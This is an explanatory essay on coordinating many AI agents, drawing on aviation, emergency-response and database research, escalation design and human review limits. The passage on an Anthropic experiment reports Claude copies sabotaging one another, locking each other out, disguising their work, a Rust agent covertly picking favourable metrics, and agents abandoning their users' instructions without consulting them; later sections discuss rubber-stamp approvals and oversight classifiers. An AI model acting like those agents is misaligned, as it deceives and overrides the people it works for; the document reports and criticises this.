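In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot raised this again eight seconds before the collision. Nobody in the cockpit said that TCAS had priority.

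The controller and TCAS had each offered a workable solution. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had climbed, as TCAS advised, the aircraft would also have moved apart. The danger arose because the Tupolev followed the controller and the Boeing followed TCAS, so both descended.

The written rules did not settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's flight manual described visual observation and obedience to controllers as the most important means of avoiding collisions, but its TCAS instructions prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory. The manufacturer's guide told pilots to follow advisories but also described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control. The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the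 UN agency for aviation, let pilots use their best judgement. BFU concluded that the rules were incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this among the systemic causes of the accident, along with the staffing in Zurich.

A clear rule existed, but in a less prominent place. ICAO (2002) pointed out in a letter to member states that it had told pilots in its 1997 training guidance to follow an advisory if a controller's instruction conflicted with it. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The Tupolev's crew had studied TCAS and passed a test, but their company had no simulator equipped with it.

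The BFU thought that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. That is plausible, since they had already started down when the TCAS advisory came. If so, they obeyed the controller rather than TCAS because the controller's instruction happened to come first.

### How the rules of the air changed

A similar conflict had nearly caused a mid-air collision over Japan in January 2001. A Boeing 747 pilot who had clearance to descend ignored an advisory to climb, while a DC-10 pilot obeyed an advisory to descend. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reported that the aircraft came within 10 metres of each other. The Japanese investigators published their findings on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision in Germany.

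ICAO wrote to its member states that August, asking them to act urgently. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) explains why the onboard advisory has to take priority over the controller's instructions. The controller may not know about the advisory and so may contradict it, whereas the systems in two equipped aircraft coordinate their advisories to complement each other.

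The revised text, in ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2003), requires pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take priority over TCAS, so the crew knows which to follow when two alarms sound together. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2004), the change took effect in November 2003. Another amendment required airlines to include their TCAS procedures and training requirements in their operations manuals.

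Controllers have a matching rule. The current British version is CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller is also no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging that the aircraft is back on its cleared path or approving a new one.

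Even the two onboard collision-avoidance systems need a tie-break, because both may choose "climb" at the same moment. Every aircraft has a fixed electronic address. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, the aircraft with the lower address keeps its advisory and the other reverses.

The new rule did not ensure that every crew would obey. At Überlingen, TCAS never reversed its advisories, because the version in use could not do so while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of altitude of each other. EUROCONTROL counts eight more such cases in European airspace over the next five years. They can happen when a crew ignores an advisory or when one aircraft has no TCAS. A later version detects that the aircraft are still converging and can reverse the advisories.

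The retailer needs to set its own order of precedence before its agents conflict. Suppose 13 checkout servers are running on a quiet night and the security agent tries to disconnect two that show signs of intrusion. That would leave 11, one fewer than the minimum of 12. The heads of security and operations can agree in an afternoon which rule should take precedence, but the two duty staff would probably struggle to do so at three in the morning. The register can store the agreed order, with a fixed number for each agent to break ties.

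This order may sometimes put software above a person, as it does in aviation. If the budget analyst tells the cost agent to cut down to ten servers, the software should refuse until the head of operations changes the minimum. It should also tell everyone concerned that it has refused, since the Zurich controller kept giving instructions partly because he did not know that the Boeing was descending.

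### Why locks and retries are slow

Precedence determines which agent gives way, but that agent may still lose a lot of work. Databases have two classic methods for keeping concurrent work correct, and both are designed for tasks that take milliseconds.

In two-phase locking, a program takes a shared lock on every record it reads and an exclusive lock on every record it changes, and holds them until it finishes. Several programs can hold a shared lock on the same record, but no other program can use a record under an exclusive lock. An AI agent might hold its locks for ten minutes while it reasons. Agents also read so widely at the start that they lock many records they will never change.

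Deadlocks then become common. Suppose the cost agent and the deployment agent have both read the list of checkout servers, so each has a shared lock on it. When each asks for an exclusive lock to change the list, each has to wait for the other to release its shared lock. The system has to cancel one of them.

The second method is optimistic concurrency control, or cancel and retry. Each program works on a private copy without locks, and at the end the system checks whether anything the program read has changed. If so, the program discards all its work and starts again, so an agent can lose ten minutes of reasoning to a single conflict.

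Lyu and colleagues timed locking and cancel-and-retry on the faulty canary, the trial copy of a service that one agent built from a bad image while another was repairing the original. The two agents needed 50.2 seconds to do the work correctly one after the other. With locking, they deadlocked after about 16 seconds and the agent building the canary had to start again, so the work took 53.1 seconds. With cancel-and-retry, the same agent threw away about 32 seconds of work, and the total was 63.7 seconds.

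Both methods also have trouble with live systems. An agent can't keep its changes to a running cluster in a private copy, because it has to see their effects before it can continue. If the system cancels an agent in a deadlock, the agent's changes stay in place unless something reverses them.

### CoAgent's fixed order

Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, instead lets agents keep working and tells them what has changed. Each agent uses its own judgement to decide whether the change matters, which an ordinary database program cannot do. All the agents' actions pass through CoAgent, which works in six steps:

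1. **Order.** Before the agents start, CoAgent gives each one a place in a serial order, which the final result has to match.
2. **Reading.** An agent sees its own changes and those of agents before it in the order, but not those of agents after it. CoAgent can supply a saved copy or an earlier result. If neither will do, it temporarily undoes the later agents' changes.
3. **Writing.** Changes take effect immediately. For each one that it can reverse, CoAgent has an inverse action ready, such as restoring the previous number of servers.
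4. **Notification.** If an agent changes something that an agent after it has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent. Notifications never go the other way.
5. **Repair.** The later agent decides whether the change affects its work. If so, it corrects only the actions that relied on the old information.
6. **Reordering.** If an earlier agent's change arrives after a later agent's change to the same thing, CoAgent uses inverse actions to put the two in the right order.

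As an example of the last step, suppose there are 20 servers and the later agent adds four, making 24. The earlier agent's instruction to set the number to 12 then arrives late. CoAgent removes the four, sets the number to 12 and adds the four again, which leaves 16. If the later agent had instead set the number to 20, CoAgent would record the late instruction but leave 20 servers running, because the later agent would have replaced the 12 anyway.

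Lyu and colleagues use two small tasks to explain why notifications must go only one way. Agent A has to set x to half of y, and agent B has to set y to half of x. Suppose both numbers start at 8 and both agents read them at the same time. A sets x to 4, and B sets y to 4.

If CoAgent notified both agents of every change, each would learn that the number it used was out of date and halve the new one. With A before B in a fixed order, only B gets a notification:

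| Stage | Notifications both ways | A before B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | x = 8, y = 8 | x = 8, y = 8 |
| First changes | x = 4, y = 4 | x = 4, y = 4 |
| First repairs | x = 2, y = 2 | x = 4, y = 2 |
| Second repairs | x = 1, y = 1 | Finished |
| Third repairs | x = 0.5, y = 0.5 | |

The first version never ends, although each agent responds correctly every time. In the second version, B learns that x is now 4, sets y to 2 and stops. The result is the same as if A had finished before B started. If A looked at y again, CoAgent would still show A the value 8.

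If two agents set the same number, the later agent in this order overwrites the earlier one's value, so the retailer should not automatically put its most important agent first. The order also does not reconcile incompatible targets, so it would not have ended the loop between the cost and reliability agents.

### How CoAgent performed

CoAgent produced the right result on the canary in 32.8 seconds. When the first agent repaired the original service, CoAgent notified the agent building the canary, which found that only the canary's image was wrong. That agent changed the image setting and kept the rest of its work, completing the correction 6.4 seconds after the first agent's repair.

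Lyu and colleagues then ran each of their ten pairs of conflicting tasks ten times under every method, using DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model. These are the averages compared with running the two agents one after the other:

| Method | Speed | Tokens used | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | About the same | Only 13% of runs gave a correct result |
| Locking | 1.04 times | Substantially more | 0.81 deadlocks a run |
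| Cancel and retry | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | 0.95 cancellations a run |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | 5% of runs failed because an agent misjudged a notification |

CoAgent therefore kept most of the speed of uncoordinated work and stayed within 5% of the correctness of serial work. Locking and retrying gave much more reliable results than no coordination, but removed nearly all the benefit of running two agents at once.

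These tests probably show locking and retries at their worst, because every pair of tasks conflicted. If agents rarely touched the same things, few would have to wait or start again. Each test also had only two agents, so the figures are weak evidence about a fleet of 60, where one change might trigger notifications to many others.

A 1.4-times speedup also means that running the two agents one after the other took only 40% longer. For two short jobs at the retailer, making one agent wait is simpler. CoAgent's approach makes more sense when tasks are long or many agents would have to queue.

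### Three assumptions

Lyu and colleagues prove that CoAgent's result matches the serial order if three assumptions hold. The proof applies once every agent has finished and dealt with its notifications. Because its agents work all night, the retailer would have to divide their work into tasks that end.

The first assumption, that each agent would succeed if it worked alone, is often false for difficult work. In a separate test of 71 cluster maintenance tasks with a stronger DeepSeek model, agents completed 63 using CoAgent's tools and 45 using an ordinary command line. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the list of tools, which gave agents hints about what to check. No ordering of agents would fix the eight tasks that still failed with CoAgent's tools. The assumption also requires that the tasks make sense in any order, so it does not cover the retailer's incompatible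 server targets.

The second is that agents act only through registered tools, which declare what they read and change, and that they deal with a notification before their next action. An agent with direct access to a command line could change a server without CoAgent detecting it. The retailer can prevent this by removing that access. But an engineer who logs in to fix a fault also bypasses CoAgent, as does an old program that resizes the server group on a schedule. Their changes need to go through the same system, or at least trigger notifications.

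Agents are less likely to look for a way around the tools if they can get new ones. CoAgent includes a second kind of agent that builds tools on request and can inspect the system but not change it. It built 25 tools over the 71 tasks, half of them during the first 13 tasks. Such an agent can make mistakes, so the retailer would want someone to review any tool that changes the checkout.

The third assumption is that an agent correctly judges whether a notification matters and repairs everything that depended on the old information. This assumption failed in five of the 100 CoAgent runs. Lyu and colleagues expect better models to make fewer such mistakes, which seems likely given how cheap the model in these runs was. But if the retailer had 20 such conflicts in a night and the same error rate, the chance of at least one failure would be 64%, so it should still check the results at the checkout.

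### Payments, emails and other actions without an inverse

An inverse action often needs information that the original action destroys, so CoAgent builds its tools in three parts. The first saves whatever the inverse will need, the second performs the action, and the third can reverse it. For example, a tool that deletes a database would first save its structure and all its records. During the 71 tasks, CoAgent built 12 tools that make changes, and all 12 had a working inverse.

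Restoring a setting does not always undo every effect of changing it. If the cost agent shuts down four servers and CoAgent starts four again, there are 20 servers again, but the memory the security team wanted to examine is gone. Customers may also have seen a wrong price before the system corrected it. A tool's developer should document what its inverse does not restore. CoAgent also deletes the saved information once an agent's work is final, so the retailer needs ordinary backups for mistakes it discovers the next day.

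Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email or making a payment. The retailer can send a correction or ask for the money back, but the customer has already read the first email, and the bank may charge for both transfers. CoAgent holds such an action until the work of every agent earlier in the order is final, then tells the waiting agent that it may proceed. By then, no earlier agent can change the information the payment is based on.

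Suppose the refund agent has 300 refunds to pay while the records agent is correcting customers' bank details. If the records agent comes first in the order, the refunds wait for the corrections. If the refund agent comes first, it can pay immediately, but some of the money may go to old accounts. The retailer should therefore put the records agent first, even though the refunds will take longer.

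The hold protects only against changes by other agents. If the refund agent has misread an order and tries to pay $900 instead of $90, CoAgent will release the payment as soon as the earlier agents finish. The wait can also be harmful. An email telling customers to change their passwords after a break-in should not wait for a 40-minute installation, so the retailer needs someone authorised to release it early.

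## Escalating to an accountable person

When nobody has told agents which of them should give way, they may try to settle the conflict themselves. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same Python backend (the part of a web service that runs on the server), each in a different programming language. All three could change the machine the backend ran on, and at first none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

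Every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents shut down one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised their own work. Anthropic counted an episode as ending by force if one agent locked out the rest, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a way out. In the remaining episodes, the agents never resolved the conflict.

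Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours, and 98% of the episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Some of those truces came only after one agent had locked out the others and then let them back in. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action faster.

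In many episodes that ended well, the agents apologised in written notes, removed their sabotage, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to step in. But in several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. In one, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and stopped following their users' instructions.

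This counts as a truce, but two of the three users did not get what they asked for, and nobody consulted them. One might have chosen Go because her team knows it, which a speed test does not measure. A contest would be a reasonable way to choose if all three users agreed to it, so the agents could have run one and sent the users the results.

The retailer's cost and reliability agents could reach a similar compromise by settling on 18 checkout servers. The servers would be 44% busy, which is too low for finance and too high for operations. The loop would stop, but neither manager would know that the agents had given up both targets.

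### Which conflicts need a person

Escalation means handing a decision to a person because an agent may not or cannot settle it. An agent may concede only what its owner has allowed it to concede. Two agents can therefore agree between themselves that one will wait ten minutes, but they cannot agree to ignore a target. Four kinds of conflict should go to a person:

| Reason to escalate | How software can recognise it | At the retailer |
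|---|---|---|
| Different owners have given contradictory orders | No setting meets both targets | Finance's and operations' targets for the checkout servers |
| Nobody can undo the action | The tool has no inverse action | The refund agent wants to pay customers whose bank details are in dispute |
| The action is outside the agent's authority | The register does not allow it, or it exceeds a limit | The cost agent asks for a 13th shutdown in one night |
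| The agents repeatedly fail to settle | They have made and reversed the same change three times | The cost agent shuts down four servers and the reliability agent starts four, three times in a row |

The second rule needs a limit, because an agent that sends order confirmations performs hundreds of irreversible actions a day. The retailer could limit escalation to irreversible actions that conflict with another agent's work or exceed a set amount, such as $500 for a refund.

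A program should apply these tests, because the agents may not recognise a conflict. The retailer's two agents each reported success all night, and Anthropic's agents mistook contradictory orders for hostility. The rule on repeated changes would have escalated the retailer's loop to a person after 50 minutes.

The case should go to the person accountable for the resource, here the head of operations. Operations is also a party to this dispute, so the head of finance should get a copy and be able to take the matter to the chief executive. Neither manager will want a call at night about four servers, so they can authorise the duty engineer in advance to make any decision that costs less than, say, $200 and that they can reverse the next day.

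### What the message should contain

A duty engineer who receives "Conflict on checkout servers. Approve?" would have to spend 20 minutes reading logs or guess. This message would let the engineer decide in a few minutes:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Conflicting actions | Since midnight, the cost agent has shut down four checkout servers three times, and the reliability agent has started four each time. There are now 20. |
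| What each owner asked for | Finance: at least 50% busy. Operations: at most 40% busy. |
| Options | 16 servers meet finance's target. 20 meet operations' target and cost about $7.50 an hour more. 18 meet neither. |
| Deadline | 9:00 a.m. |
| If nobody answers | Keep 20 servers, let the reliability agent add more if orders rise, and block shutdowns until a manager decides. |

The default makes this case much less urgent. Running four unneeded servers until nine loses the retailer about $60, whereas shutting down servers it needs could lose it orders. Doing nothing is not always safe, though. A disputed refund can wait, but a machine that shows signs of intrusion should probably come off the network while the security analyst reads the message. The accountable person should choose the default for each resource in advance.

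Software should fill in the facts in the message from the agents' claims, the register and the server logs. An agent pursuing a particular answer may describe the options to favour it, much as the Rust agent chose its measures. Agents can still add arguments, as long as the message shows which agent made each one.

Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes how an engineering leader there coached his agents to take up less of people's attention. The agents collected questions so that a person could answer them in one pass, repeated the key context, and limited how many things each person saw at once. Some teams have an agent whose only job is to decide which messages to group and which to pass on. At the retailer, cases with a safe default and a morning deadline could go out together at eight o'clock.

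### The Manchester Arena bombing, 2017

At 22:31 on 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people as the crowd left a concert at the Manchester Arena. The second volume of the Manchester Arena Inquiry's report (2022) examined the emergency response. Much of that response depended on one police inspector, Dale Sexton, the force duty officer that night.

Sexton learned of the attack at 22:34 and immediately became tactical and strategic commander for Greater Manchester Police. At 22:40 he also took command of the firearms operation at both levels. At 22:47, after mistaken reports of gunshots, he declared Operation Plato, the national plan for a marauding armed terrorist. The police plan required him to tell the other emergency services, but he did not. By 22:57 he was difficult to reach by telephone, according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened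 by number of tasks’* (2022).

The other services learned of the declaration about an hour and a half later. Another police commander told a fire officer at police headquarters at 00:15 and an ambulance commander at 00:18. Also at 00:15, a second fire officer asked the fire control room whether the police had declared Operation Plato, and the control room told him that they had not.

The services did not agree on a meeting point either. By 22:43 the fire service had chosen Philips Park fire station, the British Transport Police had chosen the Fishdock car park, and the ambulance service was sending crews to Manchester Central fire station. Nobody set up a forward command post for senior officers. *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* (Jacques, 2022) lists this among the inquiry's 12 key failures.

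Philips Park was three miles from the Arena. Andy Berry, the fire officer responsible for liaising with other services, had rejected a police inspector's suggestion of a car park near the Arena. As a result, engines from Manchester Central drove away from the attack and passed ambulances going the other way. The Independent's *Mobilising miles from scene ‘led to fire crews arriving two hours later’* reports that Berry was effectively in charge of the fire service's response while he drove 20 miles from home and got lost because of diversions. He assumed early on that armed terrorists were involved and, with little information, overestimated the risk.

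The first fire engine reached the scene at 00:36, which was 57 minutes after rescuers had brought the last living casualty out of the City Room, the foyer where the bomb exploded. Police officers, arena staff and members of the public had carried the injured out on advertising hoardings, crowd barriers and tables, while the firefighters, who had suitable stretchers, waited elsewhere. The fire service's default was in effect to wait at a distance, which protected the crews but not the injured.

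People at the scene had better information. The police commander there thought the City Room was safe enough for rescuers to work in without special protection, and so did the only paramedic who entered it in the first 44 minutes. Nobody from the police or the other services asked for the commander's opinion.

The inquiry concluded that one of the dead, John Atkinson, would probably have survived if the response had been better, and that there was a remote possibility of saving another, Saffie-Rose Roussos. These findings are about the whole response, so they do not show what difference the missing declaration made by itself.

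Sexton told the inquiry that he was not overwhelmed and had deliberately kept the declaration from the other services because he feared they would not send key responders into the City Room. Saunders rejected this account and found that Sexton had overlooked the task because he "simply had too much to do". The police had known about the risk for a year. The duty officer in an exercise in May 2016 was also overwhelmed, and an inspector warned an assistant chief constable that year that the problem needed urgent attention. Greater Manchester Police later admitted that it had not acted on lessons from exercises that could have reduced the burden.

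Other people could have corrected the mistake, but almost all the senior commanders told the inquiry that it was not their job to check whether subordinates had done what they should. Saunders thought senior fire officers were similarly reluctant to step outside their roles. He accepted that Sexton's unavailability had played a very significant part in the fire service's delay, but said that an entire service should not stall because one telephone goes unanswered.

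The emergency services have since made it easier to reach one another. Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *GMFRS improvements since 2017* lists a shared radio channel, which the control rooms test three times a day, and a dedicated line to the force duty officer. The inquiry also recommended that duty officers not have to handle media enquiries, which may help more than another telephone line because it leaves the officer with less to do.

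The retailer can automate the step that Sexton missed. When the duty engineer declares an incident, the same command can notify every supervisor and record who acknowledges it. If the engineer does not answer an urgent case within five minutes, the software can send it to a named deputy with the same authority. But if 40 cases arrive at once, the engineer and the deputy will both have too much to do.

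### How many agents one person can handle

Researchers who study how people control several robots at once use a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can keep working. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to attend to it:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

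The extra one is the robot that the person is attending to.

If each of the retailer's 60 agents raises one case every two hours, and each case takes a reviewer four minutes, an agent works alone for 116 minutes between cases. The fan-out, or the number of agents one reviewer can handle, is 116 ÷ 4 + 1 = 30, so two reviewers should be just enough for 60 agents.

They would be enough only if each new case arrived exactly when a reviewer finished the last one. The formula leaves no time for breaks or for working out what a new case is about. It also assumes that every agent needs attention equally often and that somebody knows how long an agent can safely work alone. The retailer's cost agent, for example, might have seemed to need no attention during its night-long loop.

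The 60 agents raise 30 cases an hour and each reviewer can handle 15, so two reviewers would have to work every minute to keep up. Because cases arrive unevenly, a reviewer will sometimes have none, and the two cannot make up that lost time later. By queueing theory, the backlog would grow on average to about 15 cases by the end of an eight-hour shift, when a new case would wait about half an hour.

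Three reviewers can handle 45 cases an hour. To find the average wait, one first needs the chance that all three are busy when a case arrives. In the long run, the system moves from no cases to one as often as it moves back. Cases arrive at 30 an hour and a single reviewer finishes 15, so having one case in the system is twice as likely as having none. The same reasoning for larger numbers gives relative likelihoods of 1 for no cases, 2 for one, 2 for two and 4 for three or more. The chance that all three reviewers are busy is therefore 4/9, and the average wait is that chance divided by their spare capacity:

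(4/9) ÷ (45 − 30) ≈ 0.030 hours ≈ 1.8 minutes

During an incident, agents might raise cases three times as often:

| Cases an hour | Reviewers | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | Keeps growing |
| 30 | 3 | 1.8 minutes |
| 30 | 4 | 0.3 minutes |
| 90 | 3 | Keeps growing |
| 90 | 6 | Keeps growing |
| 90 | 7 | 2.5 minutes |

With three reviewers, a one-hour incident would leave about 45 cases waiting. The last of these would wait about an hour, and the reviewers would need three more hours to clear the backlog after the rate returned to normal.

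These figures assume that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most take less than four minutes and a few take much longer, and that reviewers handle them in order of arrival. They also assume that agents keep raising new cases while old ones wait. If agents instead stop until they get an answer, the queue cannot grow forever, but more and more of the fleet will be idle.

Real cases will probably be less evenly spread. One fault can affect 20 agents at once, and copies of the same model may all escalate the same question. Reviewers are also not interchangeable, since a budget analyst may have no authority over a security case. If each of the three reviewers could take only a different third of the cases, the average wait would rise from 1.8 minutes to 8 minutes.

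With three reviewers for 60 agents, each would be responsible for 20, far more than FEMA's usual three to seven subordinates per supervisor, although these reviewers see only the cases that agents raise. Keeping three reviewers on duty at all times still takes 63 eight-hour shifts a week. If each person worked five shifts a week, the retailer would need 13 people, not counting holiday cover. Each reviewer would decide about 80 cases a shift.

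### How carefully people review requests

The calculation doesn't account for differences in review quality. If reviewers stopped reading and approved everything in one minute instead of four, the queue would shorten, and a manager who looked only at waiting times would see an improvement.

Evidence from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, suggests that this is a serious risk. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites data Anthropic released in August, in which users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to take a single action. Anthropic had earlier put the figure at 93%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. High approval rates do not by themselves show carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless.

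Anthropic tested whether people notice a harmful request when approving an AI agent's actions. It had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and secretly replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) stopped it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands near the start of a session and 5% after more than 50 requests. A classifier, a separate AI program that checks each action, stopped 89%.

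The retailer's reviewers would reach their 50th case well before the end of an 80-case shift. But fatigue explains only part of the result, since testers who had just started still missed five out of six dangerous commands. A short command gives a person little to judge it by. The testers also worked in isolated environments where a mistake could not hurt them, so they may have been less careful than a duty engineer would be with a live checkout.

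Users rejected 39% of the plans in which Claude Code set out several steps in advance. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* takes this as evidence that people are good at judging the overall direction of work. The rejection rate suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. However, a user may reject a plan just to change a detail, and Anthropic planted a dangerous command in its test, not a dangerous plan.

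The same article cites *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers used the agents for longer, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments. They may have become less careful or learned which changes were safe.

Experienced users often move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. An Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, as Blockchain News reports. Some of the increase in sessions without approvals may only reflect people changing the default setting, which required approval for every action, as Anthropic notes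 in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier. Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, according to AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*.

Interrupting an agent works if the person watching it understands its task. The retailer's duty engineer cannot watch 60 agents, and a conflict may look normal to someone watching only one of the two agents involved. The study did not establish how often the interruptions prevented harm.

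Anthropic made automatic checking the default for new Claude Code sessions on several types of account from 14 August. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved severe unintended harm, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checks. Users chose which mode to use, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-risk changes to live systems.

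Poor review can also be unfair to the reviewer. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites Ben Green's 2022 study of 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms. It says he found that low-level oversight mainly produces compliance on paper and shifts the blame to whoever clicked "confirm". A duty engineer who gets 80 cases a shift, each described in one line, would be exposed to the same blame.

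### Fewer requests and the risk of missing one

The retailer could send every possible conflict to a person, or let software settle most of them and send on only the serious ones. The software will miss some serious cases, but people who review every conflict will also miss some because they get tired.

A rough comparison favours the filter. Suppose the retailer's software recognises 89% of serious cases, as Anthropic's classifier did with dangerous commands. If reviewers then correctly decide at least 16% of the cases it recognises, the retailer will catch more than the 13.6% that the testers caught. Reviewers with full messages and fewer cases should decide far more than 16% correctly.

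However, the retailer should not count on 89%. Anthropic's classifier judged one agent's commands, and many conflicts become visible only when software compares two agents' work. A filter can also raise so many false alarms that reviewers are as busy as before. Its errors may be less scattered than people's, too, because it could miss the same kind of conflict every night.

In Manchester, too few messages got through, although an extra call would have taken someone a minute. The fire control room had information that the police and ambulance services were taking a different approach from the fire service, but its staff did not recognise the difference and act on it.

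The four reasons to escalate should therefore override the filter. If two owners have given contradictory orders, the software should always report the conflict to a person, though it can apply the safe default and wait until morning to send the message. It should also hold disputed payments until a person answers. The filter can handle other conflicts, such as two agents that need the same server for ten minutes.

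Managers can reduce the number of cases further by turning their decisions into rules. Once the heads of finance and operations have agreed to keep the servers 40% to 50% busy, the agents need not escalate that dispute again the next night. If such rules halved the rate to 15 cases an hour, two reviewers would be enough, with an average wait of about 1.3 minutes. Each reviewer would decide 60 cases a shift instead of 80. That is still more than 50, the number of requests after which Anthropic's testers stopped only one dangerous command in 20.

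## Keeping a common operating picture

An escalation message describes one conflict, but to judge it the duty engineer may also need to know whether customers can pay, what else changed in the past ten minutes, and whether another agent is about to act. Agents need much of the same information before they change anything. A common operating picture keeps this information in one place. For every shared resource, it must show the current state, who last changed it and why, what is planned, and how old each piece of information is.

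Agents and people need information in different forms. When the cost agent wants to shut down server 4 at 3:09, it needs exact entries showing that the server is running the old version of the checkout, that the deployment agent's claim on it runs until 3:15, and that a program confirmed both facts 20 seconds ago. At 3:16 the duty engineer would rather see that customers can still pay, that an installation has stalled on server 2, and that the release manager is the person to call. The engineer's summary should come from the same entries that the agents read, because two separately maintained pictures will eventually differ.

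The age of an entry means little unless one knows how fast the thing it describes can change. Suppose that agents change the number of checkout servers at random moments, once every ten minutes on average. The chance that nobody has changed it since a reading t minutes ago is:

e^(−t/10)

A server count is still right about 90% of the time after one minute, 61% after five and 37% after ten. If customers move house once every five years, a day-old address is still right more than 99.9% of the time. Each kind of entry needs its own expiry time, after which the display should show "unknown" instead of the last value. Even a one-minute-old server count is wrong about one time in ten, so an agent still has to guard against stale reads when it acts.

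### A decision record

Programs can read the current state from the servers. The history has to come from decision records, one for each change an agent makes. Suppose the shared range of 40% to 50% is in force, and on a quiet night 20 checkout servers are only 36% busy. The cost agent shuts down four, which leaves 16 servers at 45%. This is what the record might look like:

| Field | Who fills it in | Entry |
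|---|---|---|
| Time | Server software | 2:10:05 a.m., Eastern time |
| Agent and owner | Server software | Cost agent, for the head of finance |
| Resource | Server software | Checkout servers 17 to 20 |
| What the agent had read | Server software | 20 servers running, 36% busy at 2:09:40 |
| Action | Server software | Shut down four servers |
| Permission | Server software | Up to four at a time and 12 a night; four used tonight |
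| Measured result | Server software | 16 servers running, 45% busy at 2:15 |
| How to undo it | Builder of the tool | Start four servers; this does not restore their memory or customers' baskets |
| Reason | Cost agent | The servers were below the agreed range |
| Alternatives | Cost agent | Shutting down two would have left them at 40%, the edge of the range |
| Obstacles and unknowns | Cost agent | Could not open the marketing calendar to check for a morning sale |
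| Expected result | Cost agent | 16 servers until about 5:00 |
| Next step | Cost agent | Check again at 2:40 |

As in an escalation message, software supplies the facts, and the agent cannot edit them. The display marks the agent's own entries as explanations, because a sensible explanation may have little to do with what the agent did. Khan's agents, for example, often listed documents they had not really used.

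Explanations are still worth keeping because they can reveal a misunderstanding. If the cost agent had given finance's old 50% target as its reason, a reader would know that nobody had updated its instructions. The entry about the marketing calendar lets somebody check for a sale before the morning.

The records of the night-long loop would look like 24 successful shutdowns and 24 successful starts if they were sorted by agent. People have to sort them by resource, as with the register, to see the conflict.

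### Hurricane Katrina, 2005

Hurricane Katrina reached New Orleans on Monday, 29 August 2005. According to the White House's review, *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina*, about 80% of the city flooded over some 18 hours, to depths of six to 20 feet. Officials in Washington urgently needed to know whether the levees had broken or the water had only come over the top. Water stops coming over a levee when the storm surge recedes, but it keeps flowing through a breach until the city's water is level with the lake, and everybody who stayed behind has to leave.

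A committee of the House of Representatives traced the reports in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006). The weather warning and the 6 p.m. report in this timeline come from the White House review, as described in The New York Sun's *White House Report Finds Widespread Failures During Hurricane Katrina*:

| Time | Report |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9:12 a.m. | The National Weather Service warns of up to eight feet of water because of a breach at the Industrial Canal |
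| About 11 a.m. | Marty Bahamonde, a FEMA official in the city's emergency centre, hears a detailed report of a break at the 17th Street Canal |
| 6 p.m. | The Homeland Security Operations Center tells the White House that, on preliminary reports, the levees have not been breached |
| About 7 p.m. | Bahamonde, who has flown over the city, tells FEMA's director by telephone about the break |
| 10:30 p.m. | The operations center writes up his account |
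| Tuesday, 12:02 a.m. | The White House receives it |
| About 6:30 a.m. | The White House accepts that the levees have broken |

Washington is an hour ahead of New Orleans, and the investigators seldom specified which city's time they were using, so the gaps between these times may be off by an hour. The retailer's record includes a time zone to prevent this ambiguity.

The operations center's job was to maintain a national picture of the disaster. On Monday evening nine Coast Guard helicopters were over New Orleans, and a Coast Guard plane could relay their messages almost anywhere in the country. The Coast Guard had taken Bahamonde up because its officers believed he had a direct line to the White House and would be faster than their own chain of command.

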